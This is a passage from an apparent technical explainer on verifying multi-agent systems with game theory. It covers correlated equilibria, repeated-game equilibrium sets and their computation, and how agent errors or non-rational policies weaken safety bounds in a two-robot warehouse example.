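Correlated equilibria also cover some systems that are not at any Nash equilibrium. If both robots see the same coin toss and choose A on heads and B on tails, their choices are correlated, but neither gains by deviating. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes learning procedures that approach correlated equilibria in general games, so the bound can apply to the long-run frequencies of agents' joint choices even while the agents are still adjusting to one another.

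According to the same lectures, the linear program takes time polynomial in the number of outcomes, which grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions. Many large games have a shorter description, but that doesn't always make the problem easier. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) concerns an even larger set of equilibria, in which agents must decide whether to obey before hearing their instructions. Finding any nontrivial member of this set is hard in general.

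### Repeated games

If the robots meet every day, today's choice can depend on what happened before, and this creates new equilibria. A simple limit still applies to all of them. Each robot can guarantee itself 3 per round by always choosing B, so at equilibrium it earns at least 3 on average, and the two together earn at least 6. A round in which both lift pays 8 in total, one in which both carry parcels pays 6, and one in which a robot lifts alone pays 3. If a robot lifts alone in a share L of the rounds, the average total is at most 8(1 − L) + 3L, so L is at most 0.4. (If the robots discount the future, later rounds count for less in L too.)

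Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1990) showed how to describe the equilibrium payoffs exactly. Let δ be the weight that agents give to the future, so that an agent's value is (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times its value from tomorrow on. Let W be any bounded set of vectors, each with one value per agent. W supports one of its members if the agents can obtain those values by choosing a joint action today, with each possible result of today's play leading to some member of W as their values from tomorrow on. These future values must be such that no agent gains by deviating today.

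A set that supports all its own members is *self-generating*, and every member is an equilibrium value. Each promise about the future depends on further promises, so the argument is circular, but discounting makes distant promises negligible. The largest self-generating set is the set of all equilibrium values.

As with an equilibrium cover, a verifier can start with all feasible values and repeatedly remove the ones that the current set doesn't support. This never removes an equilibrium value. Suppose δ = 0.7 and the first robot is supposed to lift alone today. It earns 0 today and at most 4 per round afterwards, so its value is at most 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. It could get 3 by always choosing B, so the first step rules this action out, and neither robot ever lifts alone in equilibrium.

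With δ = 0.9, the value of the same plan rises to 3.6. It is now an equilibrium for the first robot to lift alone in the first round and for both to lift together forever after. If either robot deviates, both carry parcels from then on. Patient robots can therefore take the unsafe action at a deterministic equilibrium, which was impossible in the one-shot game.

Kenneth Judd, Şevin Yeltekin and James Conklin (2003) made this practical to compute. They let the agents see a public random signal, which makes the sets convex, and surround each set with a polytope whose faces point in fixed directions. They use linear programming to find how far out each face must be. This gives an outer bound that contains every equilibrium value. A similar calculation gives an inner bound, and the gap between the two shows how precise the answer is. To check a specification that isn't about the agents' payoffs,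 a verifier could add an observer who takes no actions and, for example, earns 1 whenever a robot lifts alone. Like EVE, the method assumes that agents don't randomise privately, so it leaves out the equilibrium in which each robot chooses A with probability 3/4 in every round.

### When a real policy is not rational in the assumed sense

Each of these methods assumes something different about the agents.

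| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| E-Nash and A-Nash | Each agent responds optimally to the others' actual strategies |
| Self-generating sets | The same, after every possible history |
| Fixed policy | Nothing about the verified system, but the others respond optimally to it and to one another |
| Correlated equilibrium | Each agent responds optimally given its own information, and choices may be linked |
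| Rationalizability | Each agent responds optimally to some belief that fits common knowledge of rationality |

People often violate the strongest of these assumptions. On each turn of the centipede game, one of the two players either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. At every Nash equilibrium, the first player ends the game immediately. The property "the game ends at the first move" therefore passes A-Nash, but in experiments relatively few people end the game on the first move.

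Small mistakes can also invalidate a certificate. If both warehouse robots aim for A but each chooses B by accident 10 percent of the time, one of them lifts alone in 18 percent of rounds, an outcome that the check of deterministic equilibria had ruled out. If one robot's error rate exceeds 25 percent, the other does better by switching to B.

Elimination is just as fragile, because each round depends on the one before. In the version where the first robot's payoff for carrying parcels is 5, elimination leaves only the outcome where both robots carry parcels. But if the first robot was poorly trained and lifts 80 percent of the time, a second robot that has learned this is right to lift too, and that outcome never occurs.

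The correlated-equilibrium bound is easier to repair. Suppose that neither robot could gain more than ε per round on average by replacing one of its actions with the other whenever it takes it. The verifier then allows each inequality to fail by ε, and the same derivation gives

L ≤ 3/8 + ε/2.

The robots that make mistakes 10 percent of the time have ε = 0.06, because each chooses B in a tenth of the rounds and gets a payoff of 3 when A would have given it 3.6. The bound is about 0.41, well above the actual 0.18 but still correct. A robot that always lifts while the other always carries parcels has ε = 3, so the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

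A developer can estimate ε from records of the agents' actions and payoffs, without knowing whether a loss comes from poor planning or from a different goal than the one assumed. But the estimate describes the policies that produced the records, and retraining either robot or giving it a new partner can change ε.
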